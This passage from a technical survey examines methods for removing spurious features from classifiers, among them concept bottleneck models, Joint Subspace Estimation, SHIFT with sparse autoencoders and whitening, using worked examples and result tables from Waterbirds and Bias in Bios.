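Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat. But the beds in the test pictures had dogs on them, and the model classified 78% of these pictures correctly before pruning. The "cat" score must therefore have been fairly high for many pictures without cats. This is plausible, because the score measures how similar a picture is to the word "cat", and a dog on a blanket is probably more similar to it than an airplane is.

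For example, suppose a picture needs a bed score above 2 for "bed" to beat the other classes, and the linear model computes

bed score = 2 × pillow + 4 × cat

A bed with a dog on it has a pillow score of 0.8 and a cat score of 0.5, for a total of 3.6. Removing the cat term lowers the total to 1.6, and another class wins. If most beds are like this one, the model misclassifies nearly all of them, even though the pillow score still separates beds from cars. Rescaling would triple the pillow weight from 2 to 6 and raise the total to 4.8, so the model would recognise the bed again.

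HCBM might instead add 3 points once the pillow score passes 0.6 and 2 points once the cat score passes 0.7. The same picture then gets 3 points with or without the cat term, because its cat score is below 0.7. Pruning the cat term changes the total only for pictures with a cat score above 0.7.

Bénard and colleagues don't report a rescaled version of the linear model, which had probably learned more about beds than the zero indicates. The limit of ten concepts per class may also explain why pruning did more harm than in 2022. Their paper cites a replication that counted about 500 non-zero weights in a post-hoc model with ten classes, or about 50 per class. Deleting one concept out of 50 usually changes a class's total much less than deleting one out of ten.

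Their Waterbirds experiment separates the effect of deleting concepts from the effect of retraining. Their version of the dataset is harder than the standard one because the two unusual groups don't appear in training. They sorted the selected concepts by hand into bird concepts, such as "gull-like body", and background concepts, such as "harbor", and then deleted the background ones.

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
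|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCBM | 99.6% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 89.3% |
| HCBM, deleted | 100% | 97.7% | 11.7% | 36.1% |
| HCBM, deleted and retrained | 98.9% | 68.1% | 41.3% | 82.7% |
| Linear | 99.7% | 61.2% | 22.1% | 88.3% |
| Linear, deleted and retrained | 99.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 77.3% |

After deletion alone, HCBM calls most birds landbirds, much like the classifier with the wing and water codes in the worked example. Retraining on the bird concepts corrects the balance and raises worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points for HCBM and 13.1 for the linear model, though it remains very low. (For the linear model without retraining, the paper gives 0% on both unusual groups and 100% on both usual ones, and describes this as a trivial predictor. A model that gave every bird the same label would get one kind of bird right on both backgrounds, so these entries are probably wrong.)

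### Concept leakage

The retrained HCBM has no background concepts, yet it recognises 82.7% of waterbirds on water and only 41.3% of those on land. The scores for concepts like "gull-like body" must therefore depend partly on the background. This is called concept leakage, where a concept's score contains information about other things. Lee and colleagues list it among the well-known criticisms of concept bottleneck models. The leaked information may be about another listed concept, or about the label but not covered by any listed concept.

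High accuracy does not rule leakage out. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that even randomly chosen concept vectors can give competitive accuracy. A small example shows how. Let the latent vector be (a₁, a₂), and let two meaningless concepts have the scores

c₁ = a₁ + a₂,  c₂ = a₁ − a₂

The next layer can recover a₁ as (c₁ + c₂)/2 and a₂ as (c₁ − c₂)/2, so it can do anything the original classifier could. Naming the scores "beak" and "wing" would not change this, and deleting "beak" would damage everything that a₁ and a₂ represent. More generally, if the latent vectors lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts are almost always enough to rebuild them exactly.

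Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two other ways concept scores can go wrong. First, if the example pictures come from a different dataset, the concept may look different there, and the learned vector may not work on the task's own images. They estimate this risk by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, since a large error is more likely when the datasets are easy to distinguish. Second, if a vision-language model supplies the concept labels, it may make consistent mistakes, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. Random mistakes are less of a concern because they can cancel out.

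Linear layers also encourage leakage between concepts. Suppose the evidence for "bed" rises until the pillow score reaches 0.6 and then levels off. A straight line cannot level off, so a linear model fits better if it adds another score that bends in the right place, regardless of which concept that score is named for. Bénard and colleagues tested this by adding fake concepts to the list, made from truncated, noisy copies of real scores. With CLIP and five concepts per class, fakes made up 35% to 78% of the concepts that the linear model selected, depending on the dataset, compared with 0% to 24% for HCBM. The test probably favours HCBM, because a truncated copy provides the kind of bend that a linear model lacks, but the gap is large.

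The same problem appears on CIFAR-10 without any fakes. The linear model used "horse's foot" and "feline" as evidence for a frog. Deleting its 13 clearly irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. Deleting the five such concepts in HCBM lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that HCBM's drop is smaller partly because fewer concepts were deleted.

### Correcting concepts under distribution shift

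A person can also correct a concept for one image instead of deleting it for all images. If the model misses a duck's webbed feet, an expert can set that concept to 1 and let the model predict again. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied whether such corrections still help when the image differs from the training data, and found that this depended on whether the model lets information bypass the concept scores.

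An ordinary concept bottleneck model stores each concept as one number. Once the expert has set every number, the next layer receives the same input for a clean picture as for a noisy one, so the prediction is the same. Its weakness is that it can't use anything missing from the concept list. Concept embedding models avoid this by storing each concept as a vector:

c = p · c⁺(x) + (1 − p) · c⁻(x)

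where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and the vectors c⁺ and c⁻ depend on the image x. The extra dimensions can hold useful information that the list lacks, which raises accuracy on familiar images.

When the expert sets p to 1, the model still computes c⁺(x) from the image. If the image is unfamiliar, the vector may be too, and the next layer may process it incorrectly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In their experiments, even after the expert had corrected every concept, a concept embedding model was significantly less accurate on images with subtle random noise than on clean images. For ordinary bottleneck models, the accuracies on noisy and clean images converged. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid model also has a bypass, so an unfamiliar image can affect its second prediction even if someone corrects every concept.

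Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

c⁺(x) = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r(x)

H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.5, where the prediction is most uncertain, the model drops r(x) entirely. At p = 0.99, H is about 0.08 and the model keeps 92% of r(x). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that this gives better accuracy than strong baselines on familiar and shifted images, with and without corrections.

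The gate works if unfamiliar images make the model uncertain, which noise tends to do. Spurious concepts may instead increase its confidence. For example, a lake in the background could make the model more certain that a landbird has webbed feet, and MixCEM would then keep nearly all of the image-dependent part.

### How correlated data tilt a concept direction

The concept vector itself can also be wrong from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) warned that a combination of neurons may predict a concept well without showing how to change that concept alone. This problem is much worse when concepts are correlated in the training data. In Waterbirds, for example, most pictures of water contain waterbirds, so bills and feet help a classifier trained to tell water from land to recognise water. The resulting "water" direction points partly towards "waterbird", and removing it also removes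 some of the information about the bird.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is 1 for water and −1 for land, and the second is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.5. Both kinds of bird are equally common, and 90% of each appear on their usual background. The average water picture is then at (1, 0.8) and the average land picture at (−1, −0.8). Using the line between these averages as the water direction gives (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0).

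Projecting out a direction leaves one number per picture. The table gives the average of this number in each group and the accuracy of a classifier that predicts "waterbird" whenever the number is positive.

| Group | Share | Value after removing (1, 0) | Accuracy | Value after removing (1, 0.8) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 1 | 97.7% | 0.16 | 62% |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 1 | 97.7% | 1.41 | 99.8% |
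| Landbird on water | 5% | −1 | 97.7% | −1.41 | 99.8% |
| Landbird on land | 45% | −1 | 97.7% | −0.16 | 62% |

After the wrong removal, birds on their usual background become hard to classify, and birds on the unusual background become easy. The remaining number is proportional to the bird coordinate minus 0.8 times the background coordinate, so a water background now counts as evidence for a landbird.

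The usual check, whether a linear classifier can still separate water from land, would not catch this. The remaining number averages 0.9 × 0.16 − 0.1 × 1.41 over all the water pictures, which is zero apart from rounding, and it also averages zero over the land pictures. The classifier can therefore no longer separate the two, and the removal looks complete, although the background still affects every prediction.

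A classifier trained to recognise water would account for the random errors and give the bird less weight, with a direction of roughly (1, 0.3). But water would still be predictable from what remains after that direction is removed, because waterbirds are more common on water. A method that repeats the removal until nothing predicts water would also delete the remaining information about the bird.

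Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in *Probing classifiers are unreliable for concept removal and detection* (2022) that probing classifiers pick up features of the main task. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) summarises the argument and repeats one of its tests. The test starts with a "clean" model, trained on data in which the spurious feature never varies and so cannot help predict the label. Removing that feature should not lower the model's accuracy, but existing removal methods did lower it. The loss grew with the correlation between the feature and the label in the data used to find the direction to remove.

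This also undermines removal as a test of what a model relies on. If accuracy falls after someone removes "water", the model may have relied on water, or the removal may have damaged its representation of birds.

### Joint Subspace Estimation

Holstege and colleagues propose Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE), which finds the spurious direction and the main-task direction together. It fits one classifier for the background and one for the bird, minimising the sum of their losses while requiring their weight vectors to be at right angles.

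In the two-dimensional example, separate classifiers would lean towards each other, at roughly (1, 0.3) for water and (0.3, 1) for the bird. The constraint prevents this, because if the water direction leans towards the bird, the bird direction has to lean away from water, which makes the bird predictions worse. The best compromise is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the true directions.

Real concepts usually occupy several dimensions, so JSE repeats the procedure. It finds and projects out bird directions one at a time until no more qualify, and then takes a background direction from what is left. A direction counts as spurious only if two statistical tests show that it predicts the background better than always guessing the more common one, and better than it predicts the bird. The second test is new and keeps JSE from deleting bird features that happen to predict water. A new linear classifier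 then learns the task from the remaining dimensions. JSE works on the network's last layer, so no later layers can compensate for the removal.

Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, varying how often the label and the spurious feature matched in training. For MultiNLI, a BERT model classifies whether the first sentence in a pair contradicts the second, and the spurious feature is "!!" at the end of the second sentence. The table gives worst-group accuracy on balanced test sets when the label and the spurious feature matched in 90% of the training data. INLP repeatedly projects out a concept classifier's weights until the classifier can no longer predict the concept. RLACE learns a projection that prevents a classifier from predicting the concept. LEACE calculates a change that provably prevents any linear classifier from predicting it.

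| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, the three older methods do worse than no removal, and the group accuracies follow the pattern in the two-dimensional example. Without removal, accuracy is 98.4% and 92.0% on the two usual groups and 77.5% and 72.9% on the unusual ones. With LEACE, it is 61.1% and 78.6% on the usual groups and 91.1% and 95.4% on the unusual ones. With JSE, it is between 88.8% and 91.9% on all four. When the concept and the label were uncorrelated in the training data, every method had a worst-group accuracy of about 87% to 88%, so the damage comes from the correlation rather than from removal itself.

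JSE's 87.8% on Waterbirds is close to CoBalT's figures, but their training sets have different proportions. JSE, like group DRO, also needs a background label for every image it learns from. Holstege and colleagues report that JSE is competitive with group DRO and other reweighting methods, although its main purpose is to control which features a model uses.

The text results are more mixed. LEACE beats JSE on MultiNLI by 4.2 points at the strongest correlation, and the two are about equal when the match is 80%. But in the test with a clean BERT model, only JSE left accuracy intact. Holstege and colleagues suspect that after fine-tuning BERT on correlated data, the representations of contradiction and of "!!" overlap and are no longer at right angles.

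### When the true features are not at right angles

One test of JSE used artificial data with an angle of 75° between the spurious and main-task directions. JSE still returned two directions at right angles, each slightly wrong. It removed a small part of the main-task feature and left a small part of the spurious one, and its accuracy was slightly lower than with truly orthogonal features. The other methods did worse, even when the two features were uncorrelated, because removing the spurious direction also removes the part of the main-task feature that lies along it.

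An angle of 75° is a mild test, because projecting out one direction leaves 97% of the other's length. At 30°, only half would remain, and no projection could remove all of the spurious feature without weakening the main one. Holstege and colleagues reply that concepts usually take up many dimensions, so it may be enough to find parts of the two subspaces that are at right angles and still predict well. That seems reasonable for the 300 dimensions they used for images, but the MultiNLI result suggests it may not always hold for text.

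The amount of data also affects both methods. With few examples and a strong correlation, JSE may find two orthogonal directions that fit the training set but differ from the true ones. INLP gets worse as the dataset grows, because more data makes it easier to detect that the main-task feature predicts the spurious label.

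## SHIFT: switching off sparse autoencoder features in a text classifier

Joint Subspace Estimation needs a label for the spurious feature and some examples in which that feature and the main label disagree. Many datasets have neither. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) proposes SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for such cases. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to write a text classifier's activations as weighted sums of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. A person then looks at the features that affect the classifier most and switches off those unrelated to the task.

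### Professors and nurses

The experiment uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier could label every biography correctly using gender alone. Rebalancing can't help because the training set has no female professors or male nurses to sample more often. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

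The classifier is a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each of the model's six layers. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, so there are more than half a million in total, too many for a person to inspect.

SHIFT therefore starts by estimating how much each feature affects the classifier. If m is the classifier's loss and a is the feature's strength in one text, the effect is

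m(with a set to 0) − m(with a unchanged)

Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the network for every feature. A faster estimate multiplies the gradient of m with respect to a by the planned change, −a. This fails when m has levelled off at the current value of a. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a until a reaches 1, then stays constant, and the feature's current strength is 2. Setting the feature to zero would lower m by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues instead average the gradients at ten points between the current value and zero. Half of those points have a gradient of 1 and half have a gradient of 0, so the estimate is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is correct.

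The researchers summed each feature's effects over all the words of a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the 67 features above a threshold. For each one, they looked at the texts that activate it most and at the words it makes the language model more or less likely to predict. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. SHIFT sets these 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrains the classifier on the same biased data with the features still switched off.

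### What switching the features off achieved

Marks and colleagues later repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as man and "nurse" as woman, so the ideal is 50%.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
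|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
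| Features chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier on how similar each text's representation is to a list of concept vectors. The two rows "chosen with test labels" give results after removing the neurons or features that contribute most to gender accuracy on balanced data. A real user wouldn't have this balanced data.

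The original Pythia classifier relied heavily on gender. Its profession and gender accuracies together imply that it got about 99% of male professors and female nurses right, but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses. With SHIFT and retraining, it does about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although its training data included no female professors.

Marks and colleagues judged 43 of the Gemma classifier's 46 features irrelevant and switched them off. Gender accuracy is then close to 50%, but worst-group accuracy is only 50.0%. This may be because the classifier's threshold suited scores that included gender, so without gender it leans towards one profession for men and women alike. The bird classifier in the worked example had the same problem after the water code was removed. Retraining raises worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, so the information about profession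 was still there.

Removing neurons works much worse than removing features. Marks and colleagues abandoned a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even when theyched neurons using test labels, removing them from Gemma lowered worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%, because the neurons that carry gender also help predict profession.

In the row for Pythia with features chosen using test labels, the worst-group accuracy is inconsistent with the other figures. If the four groups are equally large and accuracy is 88.5% for profession and 54.3% for gender, no group's profession accuracy can be below about 68%. It is therefore doubtful that human judgement beat test labels by the apparent 13 points on the worst group. Human judgement still did well, since it matched test labels on the other measures.

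Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are, but they designed this test around gender themselves, so the judges knew what to look for. The volunteers who pruned concept bottleneck models on MetaShift did not know the bias, which makes that experiment a fairer test of human judgement. It is also easier to see that "she" is irrelevant to being a nurse than to decide whether a feature for, say, hospital employers is relevant.

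### How much of the work pronouns do

A critique on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task is too simple to validate the method. Of the 55 features, 10 belong to the autoencoder right after the embedding layer, before the model combines information from different tokens. Switching off only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The later features therefore contribute, but most of the improvement can be achieved by switching off features that respond to individual words.

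The critique also tested a simpler method, deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training. A classifier on layer 1 of Pythia-70M then reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% on the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which the SHIFT experiment used, accuracy was only 86.5%. With a different model, a classifier on the embeddings alone reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model.

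Deleting pronouns works because someone already knows that gender is the problem and that a short list of words reveals it. SHIFT could be more useful where no such list exists, as with flattery. The critique proposes testing it on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to see whether switching off features makes them reward flattery less.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

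In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the reconstruction error ε made up 1% to 15% of the variance. SHIFT keeps this error, so when a person switches off a feature, the next layer receives the original activation minus that feature's contribution, with all of ε still included. Discarding the errors in the residual stream isn't realistic, because dropping them severely disrupted the model in separate experiments on grammar. Dropping the errors of the MLP blocks and attention outputs did less damage.

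A spurious feature could remain in ε, because ε has no interpretable parts for a person to judge. A small share of the variance is enough to hold such a feature. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so if the variance were spread evenly, each direction would hold about 0.2% of it. An error with 1% of the variance could hold five such directions, and encoding gender may take only one.

Retraining could then bring the spurious feature back. Suppose gender adds 1 to some coordinate for women and −1 for men, and the autoencoder's features capture 0.9 of this. Switching them off leaves the other 0.1 in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. With the classifier's old weight of 2, gender now shifts the score by 0.2 instead of 2. But gender still predicts the label perfectly in the retraining data, so retraining could raise the weight to 20 and restore the full effect. A penalty on large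 weights makes this less likely, and so does a strong signal for the profession, because gender then adds little to the prediction.

Retraining did not make the classifier rely on gender again in the Pythia experiment, where gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0%. In Gemma, gender accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.4%. These results are good evidence that little usable gender information was left, but they don't rule out the problem for tasks in which the essential feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one.

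Other experiments suggest that the errors do contain relevant information. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) traces the same Bias in Bios classifier with a general autoencoder and with one adapted to the subject, and both have error terms that affect the classifier's answer. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that tries to change one fact about a city, such as Paris's country, without changing its language. Adding the error back after the edit frequently lowered the score by about 0.02, so the benchmark omits the error in that test. This small drop is what one would expect if the error contained some information about the original fact.

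Information can also remain in other features. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. Training penalizes the autoencoder for activating many features, and "pig" already implies "mammal", so it can activate one fewer by keeping the mammal feature inactive on pigs. In the same way, the general feature for women might stay inactive on "mother" because a specific "mother" feature is active. A person who switched off the general feature but kept "mother", perhaps because it seemed to be about families, would leave some gender information in place.

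### The automated test in SAEBench

Having a person read every feature is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model that filtered the candidate features. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and most features that affected the spurious attribute passed the filter.

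SAEBench drops the judge altogether. Its test, called Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data. It finds the features that most affect predictions of the spurious attribute, sets a fixed number of them to zero, and adds the error back. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

(accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

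Applied to the Pythia experiment above, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The automated version needs labels for the spurious attribute to find the features, whereas SHIFT is attractive mainly because it doesn't need them. A high score therefore shows that the autoencoder represents gender in a few separate features, but not whether a person who didn't know gender was the spurious attribute would have picked them.

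Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and focused on removing 20 features at a time. On Gemma, the Matryoshka autoencoder did best on this test. It learns nested dictionaries, so a small set of features has to reconstruct the activation before larger sets add detail. The original type, which uses a simple penalty on feature strengths, did worst. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs have an advantage of 30% to 40% on their clearest measures, including this one.

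Good reconstruction did not predict a good score. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct activations slightly worse than several of their competitors. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found a similar mismatch. Autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's predictions matched others on prediction loss but scored notably lower on removing spurious correlations. In the sufficiency study by Bernas and colleagues, a mask could likewise preserve predictions without preserving much of the activation.

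Larger dictionaries also did worse, except in the Matryoshka design. They still did worse when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of features removed, so the reason doesn't seem to be only that 20 features are a smaller share of 65,000 than of 4,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one general feature into several specific ones. For example, a single feature for female words might be split into separate features for "she", "her", women's first names and women's colleges, and anyone using SHIFT would have to find all of them. The Matryoshka design should be less affected because its smallest dictionary still needs the general feature.

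The Matryoshka advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents professions and demographic attributes too weakly for the test to work well. This is plausible, but it means the main comparison comes from one layer of one model.

### Concept-SAE: naming the features in advance

SHIFT and SAEBench both start with features that training happened to produce, and someone has to work out what they mean. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, reserve part of an image autoencoder for concepts that the user names, such as "beard". A vision-language model marks whether each concept is present in a training image, and a segmentation model outlines where it is. For each concept, the autoencoder learns to predict a score between 0 and 1 and an outline from the classifier's activations. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the scores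 and outlines alone. A further 36 ordinary features, called free tokens, learn whatever this reconstruction misses:

activation ≈ part rebuilt from concepts + part rebuilt from free tokens

The outlines are meant to prevent leakage. Ding and colleagues trained the method on facial concepts and compared how well it reconstructed the face and the background. In an early layer of a ResNet-18, the reconstruction error was 1.47 times as large on the background as on the face, compared with 1.02 times for concept embedding models, which learn only from whether a concept is present. So the outlines seem to keep the background out of the facial concepts.

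Information can still leak in the other direction, from the concepts into the free tokens. The free tokens learn to fill in what the concepts failed to reconstruct, and no term in their training loss prevents them from representing a beard. If the beard score captures only part of the beard, the free tokens can encode the rest, much as the error of an ordinary autoencoder can contain information about gender.

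In one experiment, Ding and colleagues edited the concept scores of faces that a classifier had assigned to the wrong gender. They raised "beard" and "adam's apple" to 1 for men and lowered them to 0 for women. This corrected many of the errors, so the classifier evidently uses these concepts. But they had to know the correct gender to choose whether to raise or lower the scores, so the procedure can't repair predictions on new images.

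Another experiment used the scores to detect attacked images. When an attack makes the concepts ambiguous, the entropy of their scores rises. Thresholding the entropy gave an AUROC of 0.974 on CelebA and 0.948 on ImageNet for a vision transformer, compared with 0.901 and 0.876 for the best competing detector. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet the AUROC was 0.869, which is puzzling because the average entropy in the layer used was almost the same for all clean images (0.185) as for attacked ones (0.186). Clean images that the classifier got wrong averaged 0.191, so a high threshold might flag those first. The attack was FGSM, which was not designed to keep the concept scores steady, unlike the attacks on concept bottleneck models by Sinha and colleagues.

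Ding and colleagues did not test whether switching off a named concept makes a classifier rely less on a spurious one. The Waterbirds dataset would suit the method well, since water is easy to name and outline. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that concepts without a clear location, such as texture, are harder for the method, and that mistakes by the two labelling models carry over into the concepts.

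### Comparisons with simple probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features cope better with poor data than classifiers built on raw activations, as they should if the autoencoders separate a model's concepts. It compared the two on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, under conditions where there were few examples, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test data came from a different distribution. The autoencoder classifiers did better on some datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods, and choosing the best method for each task on validation data, gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone.

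The study also looked at finding spurious correlations in datasets, which is closer to what SHIFT does. Autoencoder features seemed promising for this at first, but simple methods without an autoencoder gave similar results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompts found in the training data and kinds absent from it. Ordinary linear probes did very well on both. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features could fit the training distribution but did worse under distribution shift, where concept-level features were supposed to help. The team moved most of its effort to other research, though it did not call autoencoders useless.

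Feature splitting could explain part of this. A probe limited to a few features will rely on ones that activate on the harmful prompts in its training set, but a new kind of harmful prompt may activate different features. A linear probe on the raw activation can use the direction that all these features share, as well as any information in the error term.

These results weigh heavily against using autoencoders to detect a concept for which labelled examples exist. They are less decisive for SHIFT, because in the professor and nurse data the classifier that needs repair is itself an ordinary probe. A gender probe trained on the same biographies would not help, since its labels would be identical to the profession labels, and projecting out its direction would remove the profession too. Its direction is an extreme case of a contaminated concept direction. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem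 because it learns its dictionary from ordinary text, where many professors are women. However, a gender probe trained on other text would have the same advantage and take much less compute.

In partial defence of autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a probe on the single best autoencoder feature clearly beats a probe on the single best coordinate of the raw activation, so the features line up better with human concepts. They also acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks. Shan and Mueller (2025) give more direct evidence for removing features. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, they switched off selected features in Gemma-2-9B, which reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups from names. Ranking features by their effect on the output worked for stereotypes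 about professions, but ranking them by correlation worked better for education.

### Results from 2026

Papers on several newer training methods report better scores on SAEBench's test. *Aligned Training* (2026) beats the standard autoencoder on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) adds random masking to the autoencoder's training and reports scores better than or comparable to those without it. Combining autoencoders is less reliable. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), simply pooling several independently trained ones did poorly at removing spurious correlations.

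Small gains on this test deserve caution. It uses only two datasets, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that current benchmarks based on language models are too noisy for researchers to tell improved designs apart. They built artificial activations from a known list of features, including correlated ones, so they could check directly what an autoencoder had learned. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones. An autoencoder that fails on such data, where every feature is a direction, is unlikely to do better on a language model.

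Whitening the activations may reduce reliance on spurious features with less work, because it needs no dictionary. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear probes favour directions in which the activations vary most. Suppose two features both predict the label perfectly, and the spurious one takes the values 3 and −3 while the essential one takes 1 and −1. The classifier with the widest margin has weights (0.3, 0.1), so the spurious feature contributes 0.9 to the score and the essential one 0.1. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and two equally reliable features then count equally.

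Whitening improved robustness on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations, and it can also help when added to existing methods. It requires no labels for the spurious feature and no knowledge that one exists. But if two features both predict the label perfectly, whitening can't determine which is the right one. With professors and nurses, it could reduce the weight on gender but would have no basis for removing it, so a person's judgement is still useful there.

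That judgement applies to only one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that a different random start can change the features, so a person might have to judge them all again after retraining the autoencoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a way to test whether removing a feature has the same effect across autoencoders trained on an image encoder. The method removes a feature, records how the encoder's output changes, then removes the matching feature from a second autoencoder and compares the two changes. Since the second autoencoder may have split the feature, the method also tries combinations of up to eight features. If a removal doesn't carry over, two people who follow SHIFT with equal care on the same classifier could end up with classifiers that rely on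 different things.
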